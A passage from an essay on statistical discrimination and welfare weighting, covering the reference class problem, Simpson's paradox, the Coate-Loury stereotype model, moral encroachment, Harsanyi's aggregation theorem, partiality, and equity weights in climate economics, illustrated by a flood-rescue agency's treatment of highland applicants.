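Ruth is a highlander, but she is also 22 and comes from a fishing family. Suppose applicants under 25 average 42 and applicants from fishing families average 58. If the reliability stays at 0.5, her score of 60 gives an estimate of 53 based on her district, 51 based on her age or 59 based on her family. The estimates differ even though all three averages are correct. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and it arises whenever someone infers a probability or an expectation for one case from the frequencies in a group.

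Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest group for which there are reliable statistics. This helps if the agency has records of many young highlanders from fishing families. If it has records of only three, their average may mostly reflect chance, and the agency has to choose between a large group that resembles Ruth in one respect and a small one that resembles her in several. Statisticians can combine data from the two groups, but their methods depend on assumptions about how the characteristics interact. An official who simply uses the average for highlanders has chosen that group himself, because neither the agency's goal nor Phelps's formula determines which group to use.

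Splitting a group can even reverse a comparison. Suppose that the agency keeps records of rescue trips and sorts them by the state of the water:

| | Lowland pilots | Highland pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Calm water | 68 of 80 trips succeeded (85%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Rough water | 8 of 20 (40%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| All trips | 76 of 100 (76%) | 58 of 100 (58%) |

The highland pilots do better in both calm and rough water, but worse overall. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. It happens because highland pilots made most of the rough trips, which fail more often than calm ones whoever is steering. An official who saw only the bottom row could sincerely report that highlanders are worse pilots. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell analysed a well-known real case, graduate admissions at Berkeley, in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975). The university admitted about 44 per cent of male applicants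 and 35 per cent of female ones, but the difference largely disappeared within departments, because women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

Whether the agency should use the split figures depends on why the pilots' trips differed. If a dispatcher assigned the trips, the agency should compare pilots in the same water conditions. If highland pilots met rough water because they set out late, their lateness is part of their performance, and the split figures would hide it. The table is consistent with both explanations, so the agency has to find out which is true before choosing a comparison.

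### An average is not the effect of an act

An agency that wants to save lives needs to know what would happen if it chose Ruth. Phelps's formula instead gives the level of skill the agency should expect of her given what it has observed, and the two can differ widely.

Suppose the agency finds that villages with a nurse had five more deaths on average during the flood than villages without one, and that the correlation holds year after year. If the agency had sent its nurses to the villages in the worst danger, this correlation could appear even if the nurses saved lives everywhere they went. An official who treated it as a nurse's marginal contribution would enter −5 in his calculation and keep the nurses at home. Even if his utility function were faultless, people would die because he had blamed the nurses for deaths caused by the danger in the villages where they were sent.

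Highland pilots may rescue fewer people than other pilots because the agency gives them the old boats. The agency would then be right to predict that the next highlander to join will also rescue fewer people if it gives her an old boat too. It would be wrong to infer that she would rescue fewer people in a new boat, and the agency decides which boat she gets.

### How treatment can create the difference it assumes

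Employers sometimes help to produce the group averages they act on. Phelps noted that employers who know prejudice has held back women or black people might therefore believe they are less qualified, in which case discrimination perpetuates itself. Arrow showed that employers' beliefs can be self-fulfilling even when the groups start out alike, because workers decide how much to invest in their skills based on how they expect employers to treat them.

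*Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) models how this can happen. Its simplest example uses a test with three results: pass, unclear and fail. Only trained people can pass, and only untrained people can fail. We add pilots and round numbers to the example. Three quarters of trained applicants get an unclear result and the rest pass. One quarter of untrained applicants get an unclear result and the rest fail. A pilot's job is worth 0.8 to anyone who gets it. In each district, the cost of training varies evenly from 0 to 1 among the people who live there, so the districts are identical. Many agencies hire pilots, and each gains as much from a trained pilot as it loses from an untrained one.

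1. The agencies begin by trusting lowlanders and doubting highlanders. They hire lowlanders whose results are unclear and turn away highlanders whose results are unclear.
2. A lowlander who trains is certain of a job, and one who doesn't still has a 25 per cent chance. Training adds 75 percentage points, which is worth 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The 60 per cent of lowlanders who can train for less than that do so.
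3. A highlander who trains has a 25 per cent chance of a job, since only a pass will do, and one who doesn't train has none. Training is worth 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, so 20 per cent of highlanders train.
4. The agencies compare their beliefs with the results. Of every 55 lowlanders with an unclear result, 45 have trained, so it pays to hire them. Of every 35 highlanders with an unclear result, only 15 have trained, so it pays to turn them away.

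The agencies now correctly believe that 60 per cent of lowlanders and 20 per cent of highlanders are qualified, and their policy is rational given those beliefs. But they are mistaken if they attribute the difference to something inherent in highlanders, because swapping the names of the two districts would leave the rest of the example unchanged. Coate and Loury think this mistake is an important feature of how stereotypes work in practice.

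Understanding the mechanism wouldn't be enough to stop it. Highlanders don't know which agency they will meet, so an agency that trusted them on its own wouldn't change how many trained, and would lose money on the untrained ones it hired. The agencies would have to change together, or a government would have to intervene. Everyone would gain, since with more trained highlanders the agencies would have better applicants and the highlanders more jobs.

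A law could require agencies to hire the same proportion from each district. If lowlanders are more than about 61 per cent of applicants, the agencies will comply by lowering the standard for highlanders. In the stable outcome, which Coate and Loury call a patronising equilibrium, they hire every highlander with an unclear result and a third of those who fail, which makes training worth 0.4 to a highlander. So 40 per cent of highlanders train, twice as many as before but still fewer than the lowlanders' 60 per cent. With these numbers a temporary law would be enough, because agencies benefit from hiring people with unclear results once 25 per cent of their group is trained. With other numbers the law would have to be permanent, or would reduce the highlanders' training rate.

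People may not behave like the workers in this model. Carlin, Kidd and Pot tested it with laboratory experiments in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*. They easily reproduced the outcome in which the stereotype disappears, but in other cases people invested more than the theory predicted. The experimenters attributed this to the special appeal of certainty. Craig and Fryer (2018), in *Complementary Bias*, are more pessimistic. In their model, workers also have to guess whether a firm has made the investments they need to thrive there, so beliefs on both sides maintain the difference between the groups, and affirmative action is much less effective.

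It is harder to say how often this happens in real labour markets. Aigner and Cain doubted that the statistical theories they examined explained most discrimination, since competition should drive out employers who misjudge groups. That argument has less force against the agencies in the example, because their beliefs are true.

### May an agency use an accurate average?

Suppose the agency's average is correct, its reference class is sensible, and neither the agency nor anyone else caused the difference. Many people still feel that Ruth would have a complaint if her district counted against her.

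Another economist had described it as discriminatory to reject candidates for lacking traits that merely correlate with good performance. Aigner and Cain replied that if the employer's rules are correct on average, the employer merely lacks perfect knowledge, as everyone does. On this view, a decision-maker may use evidence about a group like any other evidence. Ignoring it can also harm members of the group. A doctor who ignored the higher rate of sickle-cell disease among people of West African descent would miss cases, and most of the patients she failed would belong to the group she was trying to treat fairly.

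A natural response is that people have a right to be treated as individuals. In *We Are All Different* (2011), Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that treating people as individuals is compatible with using statistics about their groups, as long as the agency also uses the other relevant information it can reasonably get. Ruth's score of 60 is informative only because people who scored 60 in the past tended to pilot well, so an agency that gave up generalising would have to give up the test as well. Aigner and Cain had already asked whether a test score is a person's "own" characteristic or just membership of the group of people with that score. On Lippert-Rasmussen's account, the agency would fail to treat Ruth as an individual if it looked at her address and ignored her test score, but not if it used Phelps's formula.

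Benjamin Eidelson asks for more in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015). He thinks a person is an individual, in the sense that matters here, because she has shaped her own life by her choices. To treat her as one, the agency must give reasonable weight to available evidence of how she has done so. If it judges what she will choose, it must also not belittle her capacity to choose for herself. The agency would then have to consider Ruth's winters on her uncle's trawler, but not her district. This explains why "highlanders don't stick at things" is more insulting than "highlanders are shorter", even if both are true on average. It explains less about traits that nobody chooses. If the job needs sharp eyesight and the agency guesses Ruth's from her district when it could have tested it, she seems to have much the same grievance, although her eyesight isn't a result of her choices.

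The objection to treating groups differently depends on whether the treatment puts one of them at a disadvantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on discrimination points out that if different treatment were enough, white people would have been victims of racial segregation in the American South as much as black people, but segregation put black people at a disadvantage. So it matters whom the agency's shortcut harms, and how often they have been harmed in this way before. Phelps's hotel loses one customer's dinner, whereas every employer, landlord and bank may apply the same reasoning to a highlander. Phelps himself wrote that discrimination is "no less damaging to its victims for being statistical".

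The US Supreme Court faced this question in a 1971 case about a company, Martin Marietta, that refused to consider women with pre-school children for a job but hired men who had them. The Court sent the case back to a lower court, where the company might still defend its policy by showing that family duties interfered more with women's work than with men's. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected to allowing that defence. In his opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, an employer judging individual performance may use only criteria that are neutral as to sex, even when they concern parental roles. He would let an employer require all parents, including fathers, to arrange care for their children. The employer could still protect itself against absences, but it would have to ask about them instead of inferring them from the applicant's sex. This seems the better rule where asking is easy, but it is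 harder to defend where individual evidence is unobtainable and a mistake would kill people.

### Can a belief wrong someone?

Some philosophers think Ruth could have a complaint about what the agency believes, even if it never acts on the belief.

In 1995 the historian John Hope Franklin gave a dinner at his club in Washington, and a woman there told him to fetch her coat. Most of the black people in the building were staff. Tamar Gendler uses the incident in *On the Epistemic Costs of Implicit Bias* (2011) to set out a dilemma for people who live in a society where race is correlated with occupation and income. They can ignore what they know about these correlations and be less accurate, or they can absorb it and then either react to people in ways they themselves think unfair or spend effort suppressing the reaction. She thinks it may be impossible to be both fully rational and fully fair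 in such a society.

The size of the dilemma depends on what else someone knows about the individual. Suppose the agency ignored districts and used the overall average of 48 for everyone. With a test reliability of 0.5, it would estimate 54 for both applicants who scored 60, instead of 55 and 53, so each estimate would be off by one point. With a reliability of 0.9, each would be off by 0.2. The fairer method loses little accuracy here, though it would lose more if the groups were further apart and the test less reliable. In Franklin's case, the woman also had better evidence available, because the club's attendants wore uniforms and he did not.

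Rima Basu and Sarah Moss try to dissolve the dilemma by denying that the unfair belief is rational. Basu argues in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019) that people can wrong each other by what they believe, as well as by what they do. On a related view, known as moral encroachment, the moral stakes of a belief affect how much evidence is needed to justify it. This view is modelled on a familiar idea about practical stakes. I may know that the bank opens on Saturday when nothing depends on it, but not when I will lose my house if the bank is closed. In *Moral Encroachment* (2018), Moss suggests that when we form opinions about a person from group statistics, morality often requires us to keep in mind that this person may be an exception. Statistics alone can't rule that out, so someone who keeps it in mind doesn't know that the guest is an attendant, even if nine in ten black people in the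 building are.

In *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* (2018), Georgi Gardiner argues that only evidence and truth bear on whether a belief is justified, so a belief that would hurt someone needs no more evidence than any other. Her example is a visitor to a firm who sees a woman and thinks she is probably an administrative assistant, because most women employed there are. Hurting someone doesn't make a belief less likely to be true, and a higher standard for hurtful beliefs could leave us unable to believe well-supported facts about injustice. Gardiner thinks the wider understanding in which the belief sits can explain what is morally wrong in such cases. One visitor may know why the firm employs women mainly as assistants and be ready to find out that this woman runs it, while another may have the same thought because he believes that assisting is what women are for.

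Gardiner seems right about the estimate itself. If the agency's figure for Ruth is 53, it is no less accurate because learning it would hurt her, and raising it to 55 out of kindness would make it worse. But Moss is right that "Ruth is a worse pilot" goes well beyond the figure, since she could easily be better than the lowlander next to her. The agency can also take the moral stakes seriously without changing what it believes, by counting an unfair rejection as a bad outcome in its utility function. It would then have reason to pay for a second test before rejecting her. If it refused to pay, she could object to the refusal without disputing the 46.

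## Does rationality or morality require equal weight for everyone?

More test scores would help Ruth if the agency had misjudged her skill, but not if it had judged her correctly and gave a highlander's welfare half the weight of a lowlander's. Someone who objects to that weight could call it irrational or immoral. The charge of irrationality would apply even to an agency that cared nothing for morality. The economist John Harsanyi did more than anyone to make that charge look promising. He proved that anyone who ranks outcomes rationally and respects what is good for each person must add people's utilities together.

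### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi published his aggregation theorem in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain a version with three assumptions about prospects, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each:

- For each person, the ranking of prospects as better or worse for that person satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.
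- The ranking of prospects as better or worse overall satisfies the same axioms.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Economists call this a Pareto principle.

It follows that some choice of weights makes the overall ranking match the expected value of

W = a₁·u₁ + a₂·u₂ + … + aₙ·uₙ

where uᵢ is the utility function that represents what is better or worse for person i, and aᵢ is a positive weight.

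Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove this for two people sharing fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least. An apple is 0.6 for Ann and a strawberry is 0.9 for Bob, on a scale where a coconut is 0 and a banana is 1. On the overall scale, two bananas count as 1 and two coconuts as 0. We want to find x, the overall value of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

1. Compare two ways of using a coin. It could decide whether Ann and Bob both get the fruit just mentioned or both get coconuts. Or it could decide which of them gets that fruit while the other gets a coconut. Ann has an even chance of an apple either way, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry. The two lotteries are equally good for each of them, so they are equally good overall.
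2. Now suppose Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut. For Ann, the apple is as good as a 60 per cent chance of a banana, and Bob gets a coconut regardless. If a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob has overall value w, an apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob has overall value 0.6w.
3. By the same reasoning, a strawberry for Bob and a coconut for Ann has overall value 0.9v, where v is the value of a banana for Bob and a coconut for Ann.
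4. The first lottery is worth half of x, and the second is worth half of 0.6w + 0.9v. So x = 0.6w + 0.9v.

The adding comes from the first step, which uses probability to replace what two people receive together with what each receives separately.

The same argument applied to two bananas shows that w and v add up to 1, but not what each one is. If both are 0.5, x is 0.75. If w is 0.9 and v is 0.1, x is 0.63. Both choices satisfy every assumption, although the second counts Bob's banana one ninth as much as Ann's. The strong version of the Pareto principle rules out a weight of zero for Bob, since a better fruit for him and no change for Ann has to count as an improvement. Harsanyi's original version requires only that society be indifferent between two prospects if everyone is, which allows zero and even negative weights.

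So under the theorem, an agency must give the highlanders' welfare positive weight, but that weight can be a half or a thousandth of the weight it gives other people's welfare.

### Equal weights on what scale?

Suppose an official uses W = 0.9·u₁ + 0.1·u₂, where u₁ is Ann's utility and u₂ is Bob's. Doubling every number on Bob's scale and halving his weight would not change the official's choices. The official could also multiply Ann's utilities by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, and call the results U₁ and U₂. He could then write W = U₁ + U₂ and truthfully say that he adds up everyone's utilities without weights, even though Bob's banana would still count one ninth as much as Ann's.

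An unweighted sum of utilities does not prove impartiality. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, point out that Harsanyi didn't identify the weights. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) adds that no such theorem could guarantee equal weights unless the scale of each person's utility was already meaningful. Giving everyone equal weight requires both a common scale of welfare and an assumption of impartiality.

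Peitler and Schlag set everyone's worst alternative at 0 and best at 1. They also assume anonymity, so swapping two people's preferences leaves the overall ranking unchanged. One of their examples shows how much the ranking then depends on which alternatives fix the ends of the scale. A planner must choose between two plans for five kindergarten children. Under plan x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under plan y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured.

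If the planner sets the scales using only x and y, each of the four healthy children scores 1 for x and 0 for y, and the sick child scores the reverse. Plan x wins by 4 to 1. If the planner instead uses everything that could conceivably happen to the children, including the death of each healthy child, one toy more or less barely changes a healthy child's score. If 1,000 toys score 0.999 for each healthy child and the cure scores 1 for the sick child, plan y wins by 4.996 to 4. Peitler and Schlag derive each method from its own set of axioms, but both sets include anonymity, so the two methods are impartial in the same formal sense even though they disagree about whether to let a child die.

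The wider scale gives the sensible answer here, but it assumes that the distance from worst to best is the same for everyone. Health economists make a similar assumption when they set death at 0 and full health at 1 for every patient to count quality-adjusted life years. Treating these distances as equal may be the right rule for a government that can't find out who feels things more intensely, but it is still a decision about how to treat people, added to the facts about their preferences.

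In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng argues from both common sense and theory that one person's welfare can be compared with another's, which many economists deny. He revives a unit proposed by the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. Whatever the merits of that unit, it would be hard to live without some comparisons. A nurse makes one by treating a crushed hand before a grazed knee. Anyone who says that all such comparisons are meaningless cannot consistently say that highlanders would gain less from the same help.

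### Not knowing who you will be

Harsanyi had another argument, which gives equal weights. In it, an observer ranks societies without knowing which member he will be, and has an equal chance of being each. If he is rational, he maximises his expected utility, so in a society of n people he gives each person's utility a weight of 1/n.

Suppose a society has one slaveholder and nine slaves. On a common scale, the slaveholder's life scores 1 and each slave's 0.1. Without slavery everyone would score 0.6. An observer with an equal chance of being any of the ten expects 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 with slavery and 0.6 without it, so he rejects slavery. If he instead had a 90 per cent chance of being the slaveholder, he would expect 0.91 with slavery and would be just as rational in choosing it. His rejection of slavery therefore depends on the equal chances. Greaves explains in *A reconsideration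 of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Harsanyi included them because he thought the moral point of view gives equal weight to everyone's interests. The observer also needs the common scale to compare being the slaveholder with being a slave.

John Rawls used a similar thought experiment but reached a different rule. He thought people who didn't know their place in society would choose the society whose worst position is best. Harsanyi replied that someone who lived by that rule would turn down an excellent job in another city because the plane might crash. Neither rule favours the slaveholder. Rawls and Harsanyi disagree about how much extra concern the worst off deserve, whoever they turn out to be.

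### Is it welfare that Harsanyi adds up?

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi had shown less than he claimed. Sen called the result "primarily a representation theorem". It adds up von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities, whereas a utilitarian wants to add up welfare. Suppose each person is cautious about gambling with their own welfare, so that their utility is the square root of their welfare. One outcome gives two people welfare of 16 and 4, and another gives them 9 each. Total welfare is 20 in the first and 18 in the second, so a utilitarian prefers the first, unequal outcome. But total utility is 6 in both (4 + 2 and 3 + 3), so the outcomes tie under Harsanyi's formula.

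Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, reply on Harsanyi's behalf. They start with a utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare and has no view yet about gambles. They then assume that this ranking can be extended to gambles while satisfying Harsanyi's conditions. By his theorem, the extended ranking must follow a sum of von Neumann and Morgenstern utilities. Because it extends the original ranking, it must also still rank riskless outcomes by total welfare. Utilities that are square roots of welfare can't meet both requirements, as the tie shows. Fleurbaey and Mongin prove that, under some technical conditions, only straight-line conversions from welfare to utility can. To keep his objection, Sen could still deny that a utilitarian's ranking has to extend to gambles in this way.

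Greaves thinks there was never much to argue about. She suggests that before decision theory, words like "well-being" didn't refer to one exact quantity, so there was no fact about whether moving from 4 to 9 was a bigger gain than moving from 9 to 16. In her view, Harsanyi was entitled to propose a way of making the word precise. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, conceded that he and Sen had overlooked a feature of expected utility theory, but he didn't think it rescued Harsanyi's conclusion.

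For the highlanders, it matters more that Harsanyi's defenders agree with his critics about the weights. Fleurbaey and Mongin admit that they haven't shown the weights to be equal. Greaves calls the objection that Harsanyi established only weighted utilitarianism "well taken".

### A fair chance

Equal weights might not be enough to make a decision fair. Suppose the flood agency's boat has one seat, and two equally useful carpenters are waiting, one from each district. The agency could give the seat to the lowlander, give it to the highlander or toss a coin. One carpenter survives in every case, so all three options score the same. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that the coin toss is better because it gives both people a fair chance, and that a theory which ranks it no higher than the other options must be mistaken. He attributed the mistake to applying the Independence axiom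 to society's ranking of the options.

His objection is more serious for groups than for two carpenters. An agency that gives everyone equal weight could break every tie in favour of lowlanders without reducing the total number of lives it saves.

Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, notes that Sen developed the criticism and that Harsanyi answered it in 1975. Harsanyi denied that welfare economists are exempt from the axioms of rational choice. Broome offers a more accommodating reply in *Weighing Goods* (1991). A highlander who drowns after losing a fair coin toss is unlucky, but one who drowns because nobody tossed a coin has also been treated unfairly. If the agency counts these as different outcomes and gives the second a lower utility, it can prefer tossing the coin without violating the axioms. This seems formally right to me, but the agency still has to decide how bad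 unfairness is, and equal welfare weights don't settle that.

### Must a rational slaveholder free her slaves?

So no version of Harsanyi's argument shows that rationality alone requires equal weights. The proof that any ranking of groups fits some utility function already suggested that none could. But someone might reply that the axioms are only part of rationality.

A dispute on the internet forum LessWrong shows what that reply requires. *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013) says that normative decision theory studies what an ideal (perfectly rational) agent would choose. In the comments, the philosopher David Pearce imagined two slaveholders, Jill and Jane, who both want a comfortable life but know that their slaves want freedom more strongly. Jill acts on the stronger preference and frees her slaves, while Jane acts on her own preference because it is the one she can feel. Pearce thought Jill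 was the ideal rational agent.

Pearce's main argument compares other people with one's future self. Jill can't feel the preferences of the pensioner she will become, but she would be foolish to raid her savings for that reason. She would be mistaking a limit on what she can perceive for a fact about what exists. He thought Jane makes the same mistake about her slaves. He argued that a rational agent tries to see things objectively, and that objectively nobody is more important than anybody else.

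The other commenters weren't persuaded. Ilya Shpitser said that privileging some preferences over others might make him a bastard, but not irrational. The commenter khafra argued that a preference influences an agent only if something connects it to the agent's planning. Natural selection built such a connection in humans, who care about each other to some extent, but an agent designed to make paperclips would have none. Khafra also thought there was good reason to treat Jill and the pensioner as one agent and Jill and her slaves as several, because persons can make enforceable contracts and the separate stages of a person can't. Yudkowsky added that the paperclip maker might know it was making people miserable, in which case it would have no false belief to correct and would go on making paperclips.

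David Hume had taken this side in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He argued that reason discovers facts and finds means to ends, and that a preference is unreasonable only if it depends on a false belief or a mistake about means. In his view, it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger. He said the same about preferring one's own lesser good to one's greater good, so he would have accepted Pearce's comparison but concluded that neglecting the pensioner isn't contrary to reason either.

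On Hume's view, reason can still correct false beliefs. Many slaveholders told themselves that their slaves were content or incapable of managing freedom, and evidence could refute those beliefs. Pearce made the case harder by supposing that Jane has no such illusions. He might say that she doesn't fully know how much her slaves suffer, because full knowledge of a pain would include feeling it, and feeling it would move her to act. Another commenter pointed out that both steps are questionable. We may be able to represent a pain accurately without having it. And even if full knowledge moved Jane a little, Pearce would need to show that it must move her as much as her own discomfort does.

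I think Shpitser was right about the word "irrational". Jane's fault is injustice, and she could pass every test of consistency and evidence and still be just as unjust. "Freeing them wouldn't serve my comfort" is a judgement relative to her goals, and it may be true. But if she says "Their freedom matters less than my comfort", she is making an unqualified claim, which goes further than she needs to. She can't support it by pointing out that the comfort is hers, because each of her slaves could say the same about their own freedom.

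### The moral case for equal weight

The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that an egoist can't be refuted if he says only that he ought to seek his own happiness. But if he also says that his happiness is good, and not merely good for him, he can be argued with, because his happiness can't be better just for being his. Sidgwick wrote that from "the point of view of the Universe", one person's good is no more important than another's. He also raised Pearce's question about future selves, a century and a half before Pearce did. Yet he never showed that an egoist must adopt the universe's point of view, and he ended the book worried that practical reason contradicted itself.

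Peter Singer addresses his argument to people who already accept that they should justify their conduct morally. His principle of equal consideration of interests, set out in *Practical Ethics* (1979), requires them to give the same weight to the same interest, whoever has it. If two people would suffer equally from a burn, the burn matters equally for both, whatever their skin colour or intelligence. Intelligence may affect what interests someone has, but not how much a given interest counts.

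Equal consideration needn't lead to equal treatment. Singer imagines finding two earthquake victims, one in agony with a crushed leg and the other in slight pain with a gashed thigh. He has two doses of morphine, and even if he weighs the victims' interests equally, the best choice may be to give both doses to the first. The malaria charity can therefore send its whole van to the lowlands and still meet Singer's standard, as long as it would have sent the van to the highlands if the figures had been reversed.

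Singer's principle of equality doesn't depend on people being equally able, so neither the findings that worried Ruth nor any other discovery about average skill in the highlands could weaken it. Opponents may object that he merely assumes the conclusion he wanted. I don't think this is a strong objection to a moral view, because someone who wants a highlander's pain to count for half has to name a difference that justifies it. Being a highlander can't be that difference, because whether it matters is what's in dispute. Traits such as usefulness or intelligence vary within both districts and would rank many lowlanders below many highlanders.

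### When people may favour their own

Almost nobody gives everyone's welfare equal weight in practice. Parents pay for piano lessons with money that could have saved a stranger's child, and most people think better of them for putting their own children first.

In *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976), Bernard Williams discussed a man who can rescue only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. A philosopher might reassure the man that morality permits him to save her because everyone does better when spouses look after each other. Williams replied that this gives the man "one thought too many". His wife would hope that he was moved simply by the thought that she was his wife. Williams believed that such attachments give people a reason to go on living at all, so a morality that made them all conditional on an impartial sum of everyone's interests would be too demanding.

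In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Samuel Scheffler defends a prerogative to give one's own projects and attachments extra weight, up to some limit. If the limit is five times the normal weight, I may keep a benefit of 10 for my daughter even if a stranger would have gained 40 from the same money, but not if he would have gained 60. Scheffler treats this extra weight as a permission for the agent and doesn't claim that my daughter's welfare is worth five times as much as the stranger's. The stranger may give the same extra weight to his own daughter.

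Shelly Kagan noticed that the prerogative, as stated, permits harming people as well as failing to help them. If keeping a slave gives Jane comfort worth 10 to her and harms him by 40, a multiplier of 5 on her own interests would let her keep him, because 50 is more than 40. Any decent defence of partiality therefore needs a separate rule against taking what belongs to others, including their labour and their liberty. A Kantian would derive this rule from the slave's dignity. Under that rule, people may favour their own only with time, money and effort that are theirs to give.

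This suggests which rankings of groups partiality could justify. "My children before other children" is justifiable because every parent can use it, so lowland parents put lowland children first, highland parents put highland children first, and no child comes last from everyone's point of view. "Lowlanders before highlanders", presented as a fact that both districts should accept, doesn't have this defence. Partiality also doesn't justify favouritism by officials. A father may put his son first when he shares out his own food, but not when he runs the flood agency and allocates seats in a rescue boat, because the seats don't belong to him.

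What holds the group together also matters. Scheffler later argued, in *Relationships and Responsibilities* (1997), that valuing a relationship for its own sake is partly seeing it as a source of special duties. Friendship and family fit this well. Having the same skin colour as somebody isn't a relationship in the relevant sense, since two people can share it without ever having done anything for or with each other. A racist who compares his race to a family is therefore claiming a kind of relationship he doesn't have.

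Compatriots fall in between. They pay for each other's schools and obey laws they make together, which may justify a government in spending more on its own citizens than on foreigners. Scheffler himself took seriously the worry that special duties among the members of a rich group give them another advantage over people who already have less. Even if a government owes more to its own citizens, it doesn't follow that a foreigner's death is a smaller loss, and a body that acts for all countries has no compatriots to favour.

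### How unequal weights enter climate economics

Economists who model climate change have to add up gains and losses across the world. Some of them have given poor people's welfare less weight, for a reason that looks purely technical.

Suppose that utility is the logarithm of consumption, a common assumption, and that people consume $40,000 a year in a rich region and $2,000 in a poor one. An extra dollar then adds 1/2,000 to a poor person's utility, 20 times the 1/40,000 it adds to a rich person's. In a climate model, maximising the unweighted sum of utilities would therefore require huge transfers from rich to poor, whatever happened to the climate. To prevent this, a modeller can weight each person by the inverse of what an extra dollar adds to their utility. The rich person's weight is then 20 times the poor person's, so an extra dollar counts the same in both regions and maximising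 the sum no longer requires the transfers. Economists call these Negishi weights after Takashi Negishi, who proved in 1960 that a competitive market maximises a sum weighted in this way. William Nordhaus and Zili Yang used them in RICE, their regional climate model of 1996.

If rich countries compensated poor ones for the damage, the modellers could fairly say that they wanted advice about emissions and that nobody had asked them to redesign the world's distribution of income. Without compensation, the weights affect the advice about emissions too, because they shrink the losses of the people whom warming hurts most. Elizabeth Stanton criticised the weights on these grounds in *Negishi Welfare Weights in Integrated Assessment Models* (2011), and complained that readers of the results are seldom told about them. Although a formula produces the weights from data on income, they have the same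 kind of effect as the official's 0.5 for carpenters. If a rich person and a poor person would gain exactly the same welfare and affect nobody else, the model still gives more weight to the rich person's gain.

In 1995 a related practice caused a public row as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for the world's governments, was preparing its second assessment. One chapter drew on estimates that valued a death in rich countries at about $1.5 million and a death in the poorest at between a tenth and a fifteenth of that. The estimates were based on what people will pay for safety. If people in a rich country would each pay $150 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, 10,000 of them would together pay $1.5 million to prevent one expected death. If people in a poor country would each pay $10, the total would be $100,000.

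The Global Commons Institute, a campaigning group in London, led the protests, and India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, rejected the idea that the value of a life varies with income. The economists kept their chapter, but governments approved a summary for policymakers in which they distanced themselves from it and acknowledged that experts didn't agree on how to value deaths or add them up across countries.

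The economists were right that these figures measure willingness to pay, which depends on how much money people have, and were never meant to measure anyone's worth. If a poor country spent $1.5 million to prevent each death from heat when clean water could save a life for far less, more people would die. But that argument applies to a country spending its own budget, whereas the chapter added up harm across the world, much of it caused by emissions from rich countries. Adding dollars from rich and poor countries together counted 10 or 15 deaths in a poor country as equal to one in a rich one.

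Samuel Fankhauser and two colleagues worked out a correction called equity weighting in *The Aggregation of Climate Change Damages* (1997). Suppose incomes are $30,000 and $2,000 and utility is again logarithmic. A dollar is then worth 15 times as much to the poor person, so we multiply the poor country's $100,000 by 15 and get $1.5 million. The two deaths now count equally, because the lower figure represented an equal loss measured in dollars that were worth more to the people who held them.

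The repair depends on how fast the value of money falls as people get richer. In the logarithmic case, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income. If the value is instead inversely proportional to income raised to the power 1.3, the multiplier is about 34, and a death in the poor country counts more than twice as much as one in the rich country. The choice of unit matters too. We could have kept the $100,000 and divided the rich country's figure by 15, which wouldn't change how the deaths compare. But a government would make a serious mistake if it compared the smaller total with the unadjusted cost of cutting its own emissions.

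Governments still differ in how they weight costs and benefits to rich and poor people. The power of 1.3 comes from the British Treasury's *Green Book* (2022), which describes how officials can weight costs and benefits by income. Germany's Federal Environment Agency includes equity weights in its recommended estimates of climate costs. In the United States, guidance issued in 2023 allowed agencies to use income weights with a power of 1.4, but President Trump ordered its withdrawal in January 2025. Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022), whose model the US Environmental Protection Agency used for its 2023 estimates of climate damage, scale the value of preventing a death to each country's income, much as the economists of 1995 did. In domestic policy, British and American departments generally use a single value for preventing a death, whatever the income of the people at risk, although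 poor Britons and Americans can also afford to pay less for their safety than rich ones.

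## Where have stated goals been used to discount whole groups?

The climate economists put income directly into their weights, so anyone who read the formula could see which group they were discounting. A discount is harder to spot when the goal sounds unobjectionable. Health economists want the most health for the money, and doctors in an emergency want the most survivors. Some philanthropists want the best long-run future, and others want less suffering. Each of these goals has led somebody to rank one group of people below another.

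### Counting healthy years

A health service with a fixed budget needs a way to compare a hip replacement with a cancer drug. Health economists use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, a year of life multiplied by a number for how healthy the person is during it, with full health counted as 1 and death as 0. To find the number for a condition, researchers may ask people how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with the condition. If the typical answer is six, the condition gets 0.6. Others offer people a lottery between full health and death, the same method used to place Bangkok between Amsterdam and Cardiff.

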